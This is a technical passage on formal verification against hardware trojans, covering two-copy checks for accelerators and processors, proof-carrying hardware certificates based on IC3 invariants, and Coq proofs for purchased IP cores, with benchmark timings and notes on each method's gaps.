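Many accelerators are meant to remember. A matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in a neural-network accelerator, stores a table of weights and multiplies a stream of data by it. Each cell adds its products to a running total in an accumulator:

```
if (load)       w   <= x;
else if (clear) acc <= 0;
else            acc <= acc + w * x;
```

Suppose one copy starts with a weight of 3 and the other with a weight of 5, both accumulators are empty, and both copies receive the data value 2. The accumulators then hold 6 and 10, so the init property fails even though the design contains no trojan. Equal weights alone would not prevent this false alarm, because the accumulators could also start with different totals.

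The obvious fix is to assume that `w` and `acc` start out equal in both copies. A clean cell then passes, since equal weights, totals and inputs lead to equal weights and totals one cycle later. By induction, this holds for jobs of any length. The check would still find a trojan that corrupted the total after a long count, because the trojan's counter could differ between the copies.

But the repair gives the attacker a lot of shared state to use as a trigger. A unit with 128 × 128 weights of 8 bits each stores 131,072 bits, all now equal in the two copies. A trojan that waits for a particular pattern in the weights would fire in both copies, and an attacker could set it off by getting someone to load chosen weights. An accumulator reaching a particular total would also work as a trigger.

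An engineer could instead treat loading the weights, clearing the accumulators and processing the data as one long job. The result of that job does not depend on earlier ones, so the unit becomes non-interfering and the old weights may differ between the two copies. But the property has to cover both copies until the new weights are in place, which takes 128 cycles if the unit loads one row per cycle. The check also misses any trigger that completes within a single job, since both copies receive the same job, and longer jobs allow an attacker to use more triggers of this kind.

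Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2023), in *G-QED*, extended self-comparison to accelerators that keep state. One of their examples has a register called Factor, which one command sets and another uses to scale its result, much as a matrix unit uses a stored weight. They call such registers relevant state. Two different histories that leave the same values in the relevant registers must lead to the same results for the same next commands. The check uses three copies:

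1. The first copy runs a sequence of commands to the end, and the tool records its relevant registers.
2. The second copy runs the same sequence but receives the next commands without having to finish first, and the tool records the results.
3. The third copy runs a different sequence that ends with the same relevant values as the first, and then receives the same next commands.

If the results from the second and third copies differ, the design has an error. The third copy is there so that an engineer doesn't have to specify exactly when a register is read, which may depend on how busy the accelerator is.

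G-QED found nine more bugs in two industrial AI accelerators that had already passed verification. It took 21 person-days, compared with 370 for the company's usual process. These bugs were design errors, and the method would be weaker against trojans for two reasons. First, all three copies start from reset, so the search is again bounded. In slides on the method, Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues say it is thorough up to about 100 cycles and half a million gates, and they list bugs that take a trillion cycles to appear as future work. Second, the engineers needed the designers' help to identify the relevant registers. A buyer of an untrusted core would be asking the supplier which registers to exempt, and the supplier could hide a trojan by including its counter in the list.

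### Processors

A processor is an extreme case of a design with state, because almost every instruction uses the result of an earlier one. The check that Ganesan and Nuthakki used handles this by running each instruction twice inside one processor. It splits the registers into two halves that start with equal values. The original instructions use one half and their duplicates use the other. Once equal numbers of both have finished, the two halves must match.

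A trojan might cancel one instruction when a 128-bit counter reaches its maximum. The solver starts the counter at 2¹²⁸ − 1 and adds 2 to register R1, then to its partner R17. The trojan cancels only one of the additions, so the registers no longer match. Because the two instructions execute at different times, even a trojan that depends on the state of the whole processor can affect one without affecting the other. The check therefore also covers the case of equal register values that S²QED misses.

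Small recording circuits prevent false alarms by tracking the instructions already in the pipeline at the start and delaying the comparison until they have finished. Finding a trojan took at most about five minutes on the simple processor and two hours on the larger one. Ganesan and Nuthakki built the trojans themselves, basing them on triggers from more than 140 papers, and every payload corrupted instruction execution. The method would miss a trojan that copied secrets to an unused pin while computing everything correctly.

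In 2023, Duque Antón and colleagues named processors and other interfering designs as their next step. The nearest later work from their research group is *VeriCHERI* (2024), which applies a proof based on noninterference to a processor with CHERI, a scheme that attaches access limits to every pointer. It found three security bugs in CHERIoT Ibex, including one that could have allowed secrets to leak through timing. The bugs were accidental, and the proof checks for violations of confidentiality and integrity, not for arbitrary payloads. *Hardware Trojans detection through automatic properties extraction and formal verification* (2025), by other researchers, addresses trojan detection without a golden model and derives its properties automatically from the signals that change in each clock cycle. No published work appears to have applied the two-copy trojan check to processors or matrix units,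 with the starting state left open and only the legitimate memory held equal.

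## Proof-carrying hardware: certificates shipped with a circuit

In the methods described so far, the buyer runs the proof. A hard proof can take hours and may need someone who knows the design well. The supplier knows the design better and could prove each property once for all customers, but a buyer who distrusts the supplier can't accept a bare statement that the proof succeeded.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula solved the same problem for software. The producer of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy. The consumer writes that policy and checks the proof before running the program. Checking the proof is mechanical, even if finding it required a long search or human guidance.

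One of Necula's examples is an assembly-language function that adds up the numbers in a list. The supplier attaches the loop invariant that one register always holds a valid list and another always holds an integer. The buyer's software computes a logical formula from the program and the invariant. If the formula is true, the function reads only memory it is allowed to read. The attached proof must prove exactly this formula, so a proof about some other program is rejected.

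Altering the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. The buyer therefore needs no digital signature, which would only identify the author, and even a trusted author can make mistakes. The buyer must still trust the policy and the proof checker. Necula says a simple version of the checker's core takes only a couple of pages of code.

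In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee had already proposed the scheme for programs that run inside an operating-system kernel. Network filters that came with proofs ran ten times as fast as filters in the usual interpreted language, because the processor could execute them directly.

### From programs to bitstreams

An FPGA receives its circuit as a bitstream, a file that sets the chip's logic and wiring. Some devices load new bitstreams while in use, possibly from suppliers they have no reason to trust, and a small embedded device cannot run a large proof first. Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner (2009), in *Proof-carrying Hardware*, transferred Necula's idea to this setting. Wiersema (2021), in *Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware*, gives the procedure in a general form:

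1. The buyer specifies the circuit and the property it must have.
2. The supplier designs the circuit and converts it into a bitstream.
3. The supplier extracts the circuit from the bitstream again and adds logic that raises an error signal if the property fails.
4. A solver proves that the error signal can never be 1, and the supplier saves the proof as a certificate.
5. The supplier sends the bitstream and the certificate to the buyer.
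6. The buyer extracts the circuit from the received bitstream and adds the error logic independently.
7. The buyer checks the certificate against this circuit, and loads the bitstream only if the check succeeds.

In the early versions, the property was equivalence to the buyer's specification, and the certificate was a record of a SAT solver's reasoning. A SAT solver works on clauses, which are conditions joined by OR. It can derive (b ∨ c) from (a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ c), because b must be true if a is false, and c must be true if a is true. If a formula has no solution, a chain of such steps ends in an empty clause, which can't be satisfied. The solver may derive many clauses that the chain doesn't use, but the checker only has to follow the chain.

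In the dissertation *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, Drzevitzky extended the method to circuits with registers by unrolling them for a fixed number of clock cycles. According to Wiersema, the number was 1,000, so the proof still holds if a trojan waits until cycle 1,001 to act.

### The inductive invariant as a certificate

Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, removed the limit on the number of cycles. Their certificate is the inductive invariant that the algorithm IC3 finds. Let I describe the reset state, T one clock cycle, P the property and F the supplier's invariant. F′ is the same condition on the state after the cycle. The buyer gives a SAT solver three formulas:

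| Check | Formula | What a solution would be |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | I ∧ ¬F | a reset state outside the invariant |
| Consecution | F ∧ T ∧ ¬F′ | a clock cycle that leaves the invariant |
| Strengthening | F ∧ ¬P | a state inside the invariant that violates the property |

The buyer accepts the circuit only if none of the formulas has a solution.

In the 4-bit counter example from the beginning, P is "the count is not 7" and F is "the count is even". For the clean counter, none of the formulas has a solution. If an attacker intercepts the delivery and inserts the trojan, the consecution formula has a solution in which the count is 0, `data` equals `KEY` and the next count is 7.

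The attacker could also try to replace F, but no choice of F passes all three checks. Any F that passes initiation and consecution contains every state the circuit can reach, and the trojan has made 7 reachable, so strengthening fails. For example, if the new F allows every count, initiation and consecution succeed, but strengthening fails because F includes 7. If F allows every count except 7, consecution fails again.

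An attacker may replace both the circuit and the certificate with a pair that passes, but then the new circuit has property P. Isenberg and Wehrheim call the method tamper-proof for this reason. But the guarantee covers only P. A counter that always stays at 0 would pass with the invariant "the count is 0". A counter with extra logic that leaks a secret through a pin that P does not cover would also pass. An attacker can also corrupt a valid certificate, which makes the buyer reject a good circuit.

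The buyer can check F without knowing how the supplier found it. Wiersema points out that the supplier may prove a stricter property than the agreed one if that is easier, for instance by also requiring that certain registers are always equal. The resulting invariant also certifies the original property, and the buyer's checks stay the same.

### How much work the certificate saves

Isenberg and Wehrheim tested the method on multipliers that take several clock cycles to compute a product, and proved each one equivalent to a specification:

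| Width of multiplier | Finding the proof (s) | Checking it (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 16 bits | 1.82 | 0.01 |
| 32 bits | 55.18 | 0.04 |
| 64 bits | 664.6 | 0.11 |
| 128 bits | 73,910 | 0.17 |

For the widest multiplier, the supplier's computation took more than 20 hours and the buyer's took less than a fifth of a second. The certificates were smaller than 1.5 kilobytes, whereas proofs for unrolled circuits had reached 700 megabytes.

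Some designs benefit less. Isenberg and Wehrheim also tried five designs from a model-checking competition. One took 2.92 seconds to prove and 1.11 to check, and another took 513 seconds to prove and 22.5 to check. The consecution formula contains the logic of the whole circuit, so a complicated circuit takes longer to check even if the invariant is short. Isenberg and Wehrheim suggest that the supplier could also send a proof that this formula has no solution. Wiersema later added this option.

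Wiersema's thesis compares invariants with proofs that cover only 100 cycles. These are the results for a competition design with about 130,000 AND gates and 11,000 registers:

| Certificate | Supplier's time | Buyer's time | Buyer's peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| proof for 100 cycles | 63 s | 51 s | 6,497 MiB |
| inductive invariant | 57 min | 1.4 s | 363 MiB |

The 100-cycle proof is easy to find but saves the buyer hardly any work, because the buyer has to unroll the circuit too. The invariant takes the supplier almost an hour to find, but it covers every cycle. Shipping a certificate does not make the proof easier to find, so if IC3 runs out of time or memory on a large design, the supplier has no invariant to send.

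### Deadlines and memory monitors

Certificates can also cover some trojans that noninterference misses, such as one that delays every computation past its deadline. Wiersema certified that a speech-decoding filter finishes within a fixed number of cycles. For ten samples, which take at most 953 cycles, the supplier needed 10,404 seconds to find the proof and the buyer 62 seconds to check it. A bounded proof is enough for a single job because only the cycles up to the deadline matter.

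This property covers only runs with one reset followed immediately by one start signal. The proof therefore would not rule out a trojan that counts jobs in a register that the reset line does not clear and delays the thousandth job.

The buyer can also place a small monitor between an untrusted module and the memory, with a certificate showing that the monitor enforces an access policy. The module itself then does not need to be verified. The policy can depend on earlier accesses. For example, it might forbid a shared encryption core that has read one client's data from reading a competitor's. For the largest monitor of this kind, Wiersema reports 111 seconds to find an invariant and 0.34 seconds to check it. A trojan in the module could still misuse memory that the policy lets it access, or leak data through a pin the monitor does not control. The wiring must also prevent the module from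 bypassing the monitor.

### Certificates for information flow

Wiersema tested two ways to certify that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. The taint-based method adds gate-level shadow logic to the extracted circuit, and the two-copy method joins two copies of that circuit into a miter. Both use an inductive invariant as the certificate.

The test designs were seven AES cores from Trust-Hub, a core for the older cipher DES and a PIC16F84 microcontroller, each with and without a trojan. Without the trojans, some of the encryption cores had no path from the key to the protected output and would have been too easy to prove secure, so Wiersema added a decoy to them. A second encryption core fills some registers with ciphertext, and the decoy clears these registers before connecting them to the output. To prove that nothing leaks, the solver has to show that the decoy always clears the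 registers first.

The average times for the trojan-free designs, in seconds, were:

| Design | Taint: supplier | Taint: buyer | Two-copy: supplier | Two-copy: buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T100 | 644.5 | 434.9 | 97.5 | 26.1 |
| AES-T400 | 572.1 | 424.8 | 73.2 | 24.0 |
| AES-T1000 | 598.7 | 147.6 | 815.0 | 8.6 |
| AES-T1100 | 650.1 | 441.9 | 101.5 | 27.5 |
| AES-T1200 | 649.8 | 435.1 | 98.9 | 26.1 |
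| AES-T1600 | 568.4 | 415.1 | 74.0 | 24.7 |
| AES-T1700 | 560.3 | 409.9 | 74.8 | 25.0 |
| DES | 19.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| PIC16F84-T300 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The two-copy version is much faster for the buyer, whereas on the Sodor processor, tracking taint was far quicker than comparing two copies. Taint tracking is slower here because preparing the circuit takes at least 95 per cent of the buyer's time on the AES cores, mainly to add shadow logic to a very large extracted netlist. A two-copy miter is quick to build, and if the design is clean, the software can simplify most of it away because the copies are so similar.

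The simplification can remove the entire miter and leave nothing to certify. Wiersema therefore has the supplier record the equalities that the software found, add them to the property and prove this stricter version. For the microcontroller with shadow logic, the error signal turned out to be constant as soon as the software removed irrelevant logic, so even this method produced no certificate and both parties did the same work.

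These savings are modest compared with those for the 128-bit multiplier. With the two-copy method, proving takes the supplier three to four times as long as checking takes the buyer on most of the AES cores, not counting the supplier's time to shrink the certificate. A buyer with a good computer could run most of these proofs without the certificate in under two minutes. The certificate is more useful when a small device does the checking, or for a core such as AES-T1000, where checking was 95 times as fast as proving.

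With the trojans in place, the supplier's attempts to find a proof went as follows:

| Infected design | Taint (s) | Two-copy (s) |
|---|---|---|
| AES-T100 | 456 | 705 |
| AES-T1000 | 406 | 262 |
| AES-T1100 | 407 | 1,106 |
| AES-T1200 | 430 | 3,597 |
| AES-T400, T1600 and T1700 | out of memory | out of memory |
| DES | 5 | 2 |
| PIC16F84-T300 | 54 | 102 |

Both methods found the leak in six designs and exceeded the 20-gigabyte limit on the other three. Hu and colleagues detected those three trojans in 2016, in about 400 seconds each. Wiersema attributes the difference to the checks, which Hu's group built by hand for each design, whereas the newer search is automatic and treats the whole circuit as a black box.

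The type of trojan probably matters as well. The search succeeded on the four AES cores in which taint from the key bypasses the trigger, but not on the three that block the key until the trigger fires. In AES-T1700, a counterexample starting from reset would need about 2¹²⁸ encryptions.

If the proof for an infected core runs out of memory, the core has no certificate and the buyer refuses it. This is an advantage over an ordinary search for trojans, where the buyer learns nothing from an unfinished run. But an honest supplier whose proof runs out of memory cannot sell the core either.

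The taint-based version can also require a flow, which helps against RSA-T100. Wiersema explains that when the trigger message makes this trojan output the secret exponent, the output does not depend on the modulus (the other number in the RSA key), and taint tracking can detect the missing flow. The two-copy version would have to prove that for every message there are two moduli that give different ciphertexts, because a single pair of runs with different ciphertexts shows only that the modulus matters for some message. A plain SAT solver cannot handle this combination of "for every" and "there are", and the more general solvers Wiersema considered did not produce proofs that a buyer could check quickly.

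For outputs that may legitimately depend on the key, Wiersema adds a separate certificate. The supplier marks the part of the circuit that makes the secret safe to release and proves that this part is equivalent to its specification. The buyer then cuts this part out of the miter and treats its outputs as public. For AES-T100, the supplier needed 134 seconds and the buyer needed 28.

The marking in that test was too permissive for a real core. It covered the key expansion, which derives a key for each round of encryption, and the first XOR of the plaintext with the key. In 128-bit AES, anyone who sees one of the round keys can compute the original key, and anyone who knows the plaintext can recover the key from the XOR result. A trojan could leak either value without violating the property. Marking the complete encryption, up to its final round, would avoid this.

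### What the buyer still has to trust

The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, the supplier's design tools or the channel through which the bitstream arrives. The following still have to be right:

- the agreed property, which must rule out the harm the buyer is worried about
- the program that extracts the circuit from the bitstream
- the software that builds the error logic, including the shadow logic in the taint-based version
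- the SAT solver or proof checker
- the FPGA itself

The proof checker is probably the least worrying item, because the buyer can check certificates from SAT solvers with gratchk, which is itself formally verified.

Because the buyer checks the bitstream, the buyer doesn't have to trust the design tools. A related scheme uses the theorem prover Coq to prove properties of the Verilog source, but the buyer still has to trust the tools that turn the source into a bitstream. Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch described an attack in which those tools insert a trojan after the design has passed verification. An FPGA computes small functions with lookup tables, which are stored truth tables. A two-input AND, for example, is stored as 0, 0, 0, 1, and changing one of these bits gives a different function without adding a gate or a wire.

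In 2019, Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner tested proof-carrying hardware against this "malicious lookup table" trojan. According to Wiersema, the method can detect the trojan when the proof applies to the bitstream, because no tool alters the circuit after that point. But *Malicious Routing*, which the three published in 2021, describes an attack that circumvents bitstream-level verification. A certificate therefore protects the buyer only if the circuit extracted from the bitstream is the one the chip will run.

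Extraction is difficult because FPGA manufacturers keep their bitstream formats secret. Researchers have reverse-engineered several formats, but Wiersema chose not to rely on their results because they might be incomplete and a manufacturer could change the format at any time. In *Achieving Hardware Security for Reconfigurable Systems on Chip*, Drzevitzky and Platzner had used an abstract FPGA and their own bitstream format, which no real chip could load.

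Wiersema instead configured a real FPGA to behave like a second, simpler FPGA with an open format, and loaded the certified circuits into that. This extra layer made it possible to demonstrate the method on working hardware, but the buyer also has to trust the layer and the manufacturer's tools that build it. Published estimates of the overhead in chip area and speed range from 40-fold to 100-fold. If a manufacturer published its format, the same certificates would work on its chips without the extra layer.

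## Theorem-prover proofs for purchased design blocks

The buyer of an IP core usually wants source code to build into a larger chip, not a bitstream. *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (Love, Jin and Makris, 2012) adapted proof-carrying code to this kind of purchase. The buyer and supplier first agree on security properties and write them in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. The supplier then delivers the RTL with a proof that it has these properties, and the buyer checks the proof in Coq, a theorem prover since renamed Rocq.

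A solver finds the invariant in an FPGA certificate, but here a person normally writes the proof. This takes more labour, but the proof can use any valid argument, including ones that no solver would find by itself. Guo, Dutta and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation*, describe the procedure:

1. The buyer sends the supplier a functional specification and a set of security properties.
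2. The supplier writes the core in an ordinary hardware language.
3. The supplier translates the source and the properties into Coq and proves that the core has the properties.
4. The supplier delivers the source and the proof.
5. The buyer translates the source and the properties into Coq again and runs the supplier's proof on the result.

The buyer repeats the translation because a dishonest supplier could otherwise send an infected core with a valid proof about a clean one.

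### A circuit written in Coq

Coq cannot read Verilog or VHDL, so the method needs a way to describe circuits inside Coq. One such language is Formal-HDL, whose main elements Guo, Dutta and colleagues list in *Automatic RTL-to-Formal Code Converter for IP Security Formal Verification*:

| Hardware | Form in Coq | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| one bit | `hi`, `lo` or `x` | 1, 0 or unknown |
| a wire or register | `bus` | a function from the clock cycle t to a list of bits |
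| assignment to a wire | `assign` | takes effect in the same cycle |
| assignment to a register | `update` | takes effect in the next cycle |
| XOR | `exor` | builds one expression from two others |

This translation preserves everything the circuit computes, which a proof about processor instructions requires. A proof about leaks can use a simpler translation that keeps the connections between signals but ignores what most operators do, so it treats an addition the same as an AND. Each signal then has a number called a sensitivity level, which marks its secrecy like a taint bit, with 0 meaning public.

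Bidmeshki, Antonopoulos and Makris (2021), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware-Based Information Flow Tracking in Analog/Mixed-Signal Designs*, explain how the levels allow for encryption. The designer adds special comments to the source to mark certain operations as sensitivity-reducing. A secret input starts at the smallest number of these operations that it would pass through on the way to an output in a trojan-free design. Suppose a core contains two registers:

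```
mixed <= key ^ data;     // marked as sensitivity-reducing
out   <= mixed;
```

The key starts at level 1 and everything else at level 0. For this sketch, a result takes the higher of its inputs' levels, and a marked operation then subtracts 1. In simplified Coq, the levels evolve as follows:

```
Record levels := L { key : nat; data : nat; mixed : nat; out : nat }.

Definition step (l : levels) :=
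  L (key l) (data l)
    (pred (max (key l) (data l)))
    (mixed l).

Fixpoint run (t : nat) :=
  match t with
  | 0   => L 1 0 0 0
  | S n => step (run n)
  end.
```

Here `step` computes the levels after one more clock cycle, `pred` subtracts 1, and `S n` means n + 1. The supplier has to prove that `out` is always at level 0:

```
Theorem out_is_public : forall t, out (run t) = 0.
Proof.
  assert (H : forall t, run t = L 1 0 0 0).
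  { induction t as [| n IH].
    - reflexivity.
    - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity. }
  intro t. rewrite H. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. At cycle 0 the levels are 1, 0, 0 and 0 by definition. If they have these values at cycle n, then at cycle n + 1 the level of `mixed` is max(1, 0) − 1 = 0, and `out` takes the old level of `mixed`, which is also 0. The levels therefore never change. In a larger design they may take several cycles to settle, so the proof evaluates those cycles one at a time and then uses induction.

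Now suppose a trojan replaces the second assignment with

```
out <= {mixed[127:1], key[0]};
```

The last line of `step` becomes `max (mixed l) (key l)`, and `out` reaches level 1 after one cycle. The theorem is then false, so it cannot be proved. The example from Bidmeshki and colleagues fails for the same reason. One bit of a sensitive input bypasses the marked operation.

Even the clean version of this small circuit leaks its key. If `data` is all zeros, `mixed` equals the key, and one cycle later so does `out`. The proof is still valid because it only counts marked operations and doesn't check what they do. An attacker could exploit this by adding a trojan that XORs the key with a constant and marking the XOR as sensitivity-reducing. Since the supplier writes the comments that mark operations, the buyer has to review every one. In Guo and colleagues' procedure, the buyer also inspects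 the starting and settled levels before running the proof.

### From DES to a microprocessor

Jin and Makris introduced the secrecy labels in 2012 in *Proof carrying-based information flow tracking for data secrecy protection and hardware trust* and applied them to a DES cipher core. Each signal had a logic value and a fixed label, and the proof showed that no secret reached an output without permission. Fixed labels don't work directly for designs with several stages, where the same register may hold secret data in one cycle and public data in another.

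Jin, Yang and Makris addressed this in *Cycle-Accurate Information Assurance By Proof-Carrying Based Signal Sensitivity Tracing* (2013) by recomputing the levels after every clock cycle. They demonstrated the method on cores ranging from a small DES design to AES. They also wrote functions that generate the secrecy theorems for any circuit, so engineers do not have to restate them for each new core.

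Processors need different properties, because their outputs depend on the program. In *A Proof-Carrying Based Framework For Trusted Microprocessor IP* (2013), Jin and Makris used Formal-HDL to prove properties of the instruction set of an 8051, a small processor common in embedded devices. An example of such a property is that each instruction may access only the memory locations named in its own fields. Proving this rules out a trojan that copies data to another address, whatever its trigger, but not one that writes a wrong result to the correct address or sends data to a pin without accessing memory.

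Two companion papers extended the work on secrecy. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Data Secrecy Protection Through Information Flow Tracking In Proof-Carrying Hardware IP*, also considered trojans that modify a secret key, which secrecy labels may miss. They instead used the full functional translation to prove that nothing improperly changes the key. They also proposed libraries of modules with proved lemmas that proofs about larger designs can reuse. The second paper, by Bidmeshki, Guo and colleagues (2017), automated much of this work.

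Proofs about RTL do not cover test circuitry that a contractor adds to the netlist. Guo and colleagues report proofs, made with a gate-level version of the method, that adding a scan chain or built-in self-test circuitry can break a core's secrecy property. Both are standard, legitimate parts of a chip that an attacker could misuse.

Qin, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Property Based Formal Security Verification for Hardware Trojan Detection*, translated the rules of gate-level information-flow tracking into Coq, so they did not have to formalise the branches and loops of RTL. They used this model to detect and locate the trojan in AES-T1700. But Hu's group had already found the same trojan with a commercial checker in 2016, so the result is little evidence that Coq can find trojans that automatic tools miss.

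The labels can also cover analog circuits. A trojan in a radio transmitter could send the key by slightly varying the transmission power, and one extra transistor might be enough. Bidmeshki and colleagues extended the method to analog designs in 2021 so that a proof can cover a secret's path from the digital part into the transmitter. Their method excludes timing channels and leaks through the power supply.

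### Less work by hand

In the early studies, people translated every design into Coq by hand, which took several hours or even days and could introduce errors. Someone then had to write the proofs, and any change to the design meant repeating the whole process.

VeriCoq automated the first of these tasks for Verilog designs. Bidmeshki and Makris say in *Steps Toward Automated Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property (PCHIP) Framework* that it supports most of the Verilog used for synthesis. A second tool, VeriCoq-IFT, handles the whole process for secrecy labels. The designer adds comments that give the starting sensitivity levels and mark the operations that reduce sensitivity. The tool then translates the design, states the theorems and writes their proofs, which Coq checks.

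Bidmeshki and Makris tested VeriCoq-IFT on two DES cores and several AES designs. The proofs succeeded for the clean AES core and failed for the infected ones from Trust-Hub. They also failed for a trojan-free DES core that saves area by reusing one circuit for every round. Bidmeshki and Makris attribute this failure to a design flaw that could leak secret information. Such a flaw can arise if the core's working register is connected to the output port, because an observer can then read data after only one or two rounds, when the key is much easier to recover.

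This automation is possible because the secrecy theorems have nearly the same form for every core, and the tool only has to calculate how levels spread. Proofs about what a circuit computes are harder to automate, and Bidmeshki and Makris doubt that complete automation is feasible. They also say that security properties are usually specific to one design, whereas Guo and colleagues expect many cores to share properties from a common library. Both views are reasonable, since a rule that no key bit may reach a status pin suits many encryption cores, but the memory rule for the 8051 depends on its instruction set.

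VHDL needed its own converter, which Guo and colleagues used in 2016 to convert an AES core with 326 registers and 935 logic gates in 1.526 seconds. They criticised VeriCoq for flattening a design's modules into one, which makes proofs hard to write by hand because they can no longer follow the structure of the source. VeriCoq-H, which Bidmeshki and colleagues introduced in the second of the 2017 papers, keeps the modules separate.

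### Splitting a LEON3 between two tools

A converter does not shorten the proof. In *Automatic Code Converter Enhanced PCH Framework for SoC Trust Verification*, Guo, Dutta and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the proof work by combining Coq with a model checker. The engineer divides a system-level theorem into lemmas about small, independent parts of the source code. The model checker verifies these parts, so it never has to search the whole design, and Coq is needed only to combine the lemmas into the theorem.

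The test case was the integer unit of LEON3, the part of the processor that executes instructions. The example trojan needs a call instruction to trigger it, then overwrites the register holding the return address, which diverts the program when the subroutine ends. In the example, this register has the address 01111111. The property is that the processor must never enable a write to that address between the call and the return.

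The source of the integer unit contains 34 procedures and 22 functions, which gives 56 parts. One procedure, `regaddr`, computes a register's address from its number and the current register window, the group of registers that a subroutine can use. The corresponding lemma requires that window 111 and register 01111 give the address 01111111. The times were:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| model-checking `regaddr` | 0.03 s |
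| model-checking all 56 parts | 1.68 s (estimated) |
| translating the top level into Coq | 3.982 s |

The estimate is 56 times the first figure, based on the assumption that the other parts are about as large. None of the times includes choosing the lemmas or writing the Coq proof, which are probably the slowest steps. Guo and colleagues say that the division reduces the complexity of verification from exponential to linear. That may be true if the parts are small and independent, but a property that depends on how several parts interact would be harder to divide.

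The security result is also narrow. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Scalable SoC Trust Verification using Integrated Theorem Proving and Model Checking*, gives one of the theorems in full. That theorem covers a single clock cycle and one instruction, and the engineers wrote similar theorems for the other cycles up to the return. Together the theorems cover one short subroutine, so a trojan that acts only during some other program could still be present. The published proof succeeded, so it does not show that the method catches the trojan.

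Combining the tools also weakens the certificate. Coq does not check the model checker's work, so the Coq proof takes each lemma as given. A buyer who runs only Coq must trust the supplier's claim that the model checker succeeded. The buyer could rerun the model checker, which would be quick for parts of this size but would require a licence for the commercial tool.

### Trusting the translation

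Coq's kernel checks a proof about the translated circuit, not the original Verilog or VHDL. If the converter mistranslates the source, the proof may be valid for a different circuit from the one the buyer manufactures. The buyer can repeat the translation, but the same converter will reproduce the error. The supplier can also test the converter in advance for a construct that it interprets differently from the synthesis software. A trojan written with that construct would be absent from the Coq version but present in the chip.

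Guo and colleagues assume that their verification tools give correct results. Their VHDL converter is a Python program that uses a parser from an earlier research tool, and nobody appears to have proved the converter correct. Automatic translation is still probably safer than translation by hand, because the buyer can repeat it exactly and test the converter on many designs.

One alternative is to start in the theorem prover. In *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (Braibant and Chlipala, 2013), the engineer writes the circuit in a small language called Fe-Si, proves it correct inside Coq, and then uses a certified compiler to produce code in a subset of Verilog or VHDL. Lööw and Myreen use another theorem prover, HOL, in *A Proof-Producing Translator for Verilog Development in HOL*. Their translator generates Verilog and proves, for each circuit, that the Verilog matches the original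 description, so an error in the translator would cause a proof to fail.

Both approaches require the supplier to design the core in an unfamiliar language, but most existing cores are in Verilog or VHDL. *Lutsig* provides a verified compiler for Verilog. This addresses synthesis, the next stage of the design flow, where ordinary software could introduce an error or a trojan after the proof. *EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs* instead extends the proof-carrying method from RTL to netlists, so that the output of the design tools can be checked.

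The buyer must also read the theorem carefully. The conclusion of the LEON3 theorem is, in simplified notation,

bv_eq(write enable, 1) = lo ∨ bv_eq(write address, 01111111) = lo.

Guo and colleagues say that `bv_eq` returns `lo` when its two inputs match. If so, the theorem requires the processor to be writing or the address to be the protected one, which permits the attack. If `bv_eq` returns `hi` instead, the theorem correctly requires at least one of the two conditions to be false. Their explanation is probably a slip, but Coq would accept a valid proof of either version of the theorem.

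The same theorem assumes that a signal called `holdn` is low. The final "n" in a signal's name usually means the signal is active when low. If that is true here, the theorem applies only while the processor is paused. As with a miter, the buyer could detect such a problem by checking that a deliberately infected version fails.

### Who would write the proofs

Bidmeshki and Makris acknowledge that the method places most of the work on the supplier. The buyer only has to agree on the properties and run the checker, while the supplier needs someone who understands both formal proof and hardware. They say that writing proofs is tedious even for such a person and that the barrier to entry is high. The buyer gets most of the security benefit, so a supplier has little reason to do this work unless customers pay for it or refuse cores without proofs.

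The supplier of a popular core could spread the cost of the proofs over many sales, and module libraries would reduce it for later products. But each new version may need new proofs, and the buyer must have readable source to repeat the translation. Suppliers who sell encrypted source or finished layouts would have to reveal designs they now protect. A large customer such as a defence ministry might be able to insist on this, but a small company probably could not.

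An honest supplier may fail to produce a proof, as with FPGA certificates, but Guo and colleagues wrote that a missing proof indicates malicious logic. If buyers agreed, a small supplier with a trojan-free core could lose business to a larger one that employs proof specialists.

No commercial supplier appears to ship IP cores with Coq proofs of this kind. The published examples come from research groups, which usually wrote the proofs themselves for public cores. These examples show that the exchange is technically possible, but provide little evidence of what a supplier would charge or how often a customer would find a mistake in an agreed property.

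If a language model could write the functional proofs that VeriCoq-IFT does not cover, the supplier would need fewer specialists. The buyer would not have to trust the model to write a correct proof, because Coq checks the proof regardless of who wrote it. Someone would still have to check the model's choice of properties, assumptions and sensitivity-reducing operations, because a mistake in any of these can make a valid proof worthless. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use AI to write theorem-prover proofs that purchased RTL is free of trojans, although some researchers use language models to propose intermediate steps for model checkers.

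## What a proof about the design source leaves uncovered

A machine-checked proof establishes that a model of the design has certain properties. The buyer wants a broader conclusion, that the finished chip contains no harmful trojan. To get there, the buyer needs four more premises:

1. The properties rule out every harm that matters to the buyer.
2. The specification behind the properties is honest.
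3. The model includes every route by which a trojan can leak information or do damage.
4. The tools work correctly, and the manufactured chip matches the source.

If one of these is false, the theorem is still true, but the chip may contain a trojan.

### Premise 1: the properties cover every harm

One gap in the properties is an output that may legitimately depend on a secret, such as the ciphertext. Another is behaviour that the specification leaves open. Engineers call such a case a don't-care condition, because any result is acceptable. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, give an example with a two-bit command, which in slightly simplified form reads:

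```
case (control)
  2'b00:   tmp = data;
  2'b01:   tmp = data ^ key;
  2'b10:   tmp = ~data;
  default: tmp = 4'bxxxx;
endcase
```

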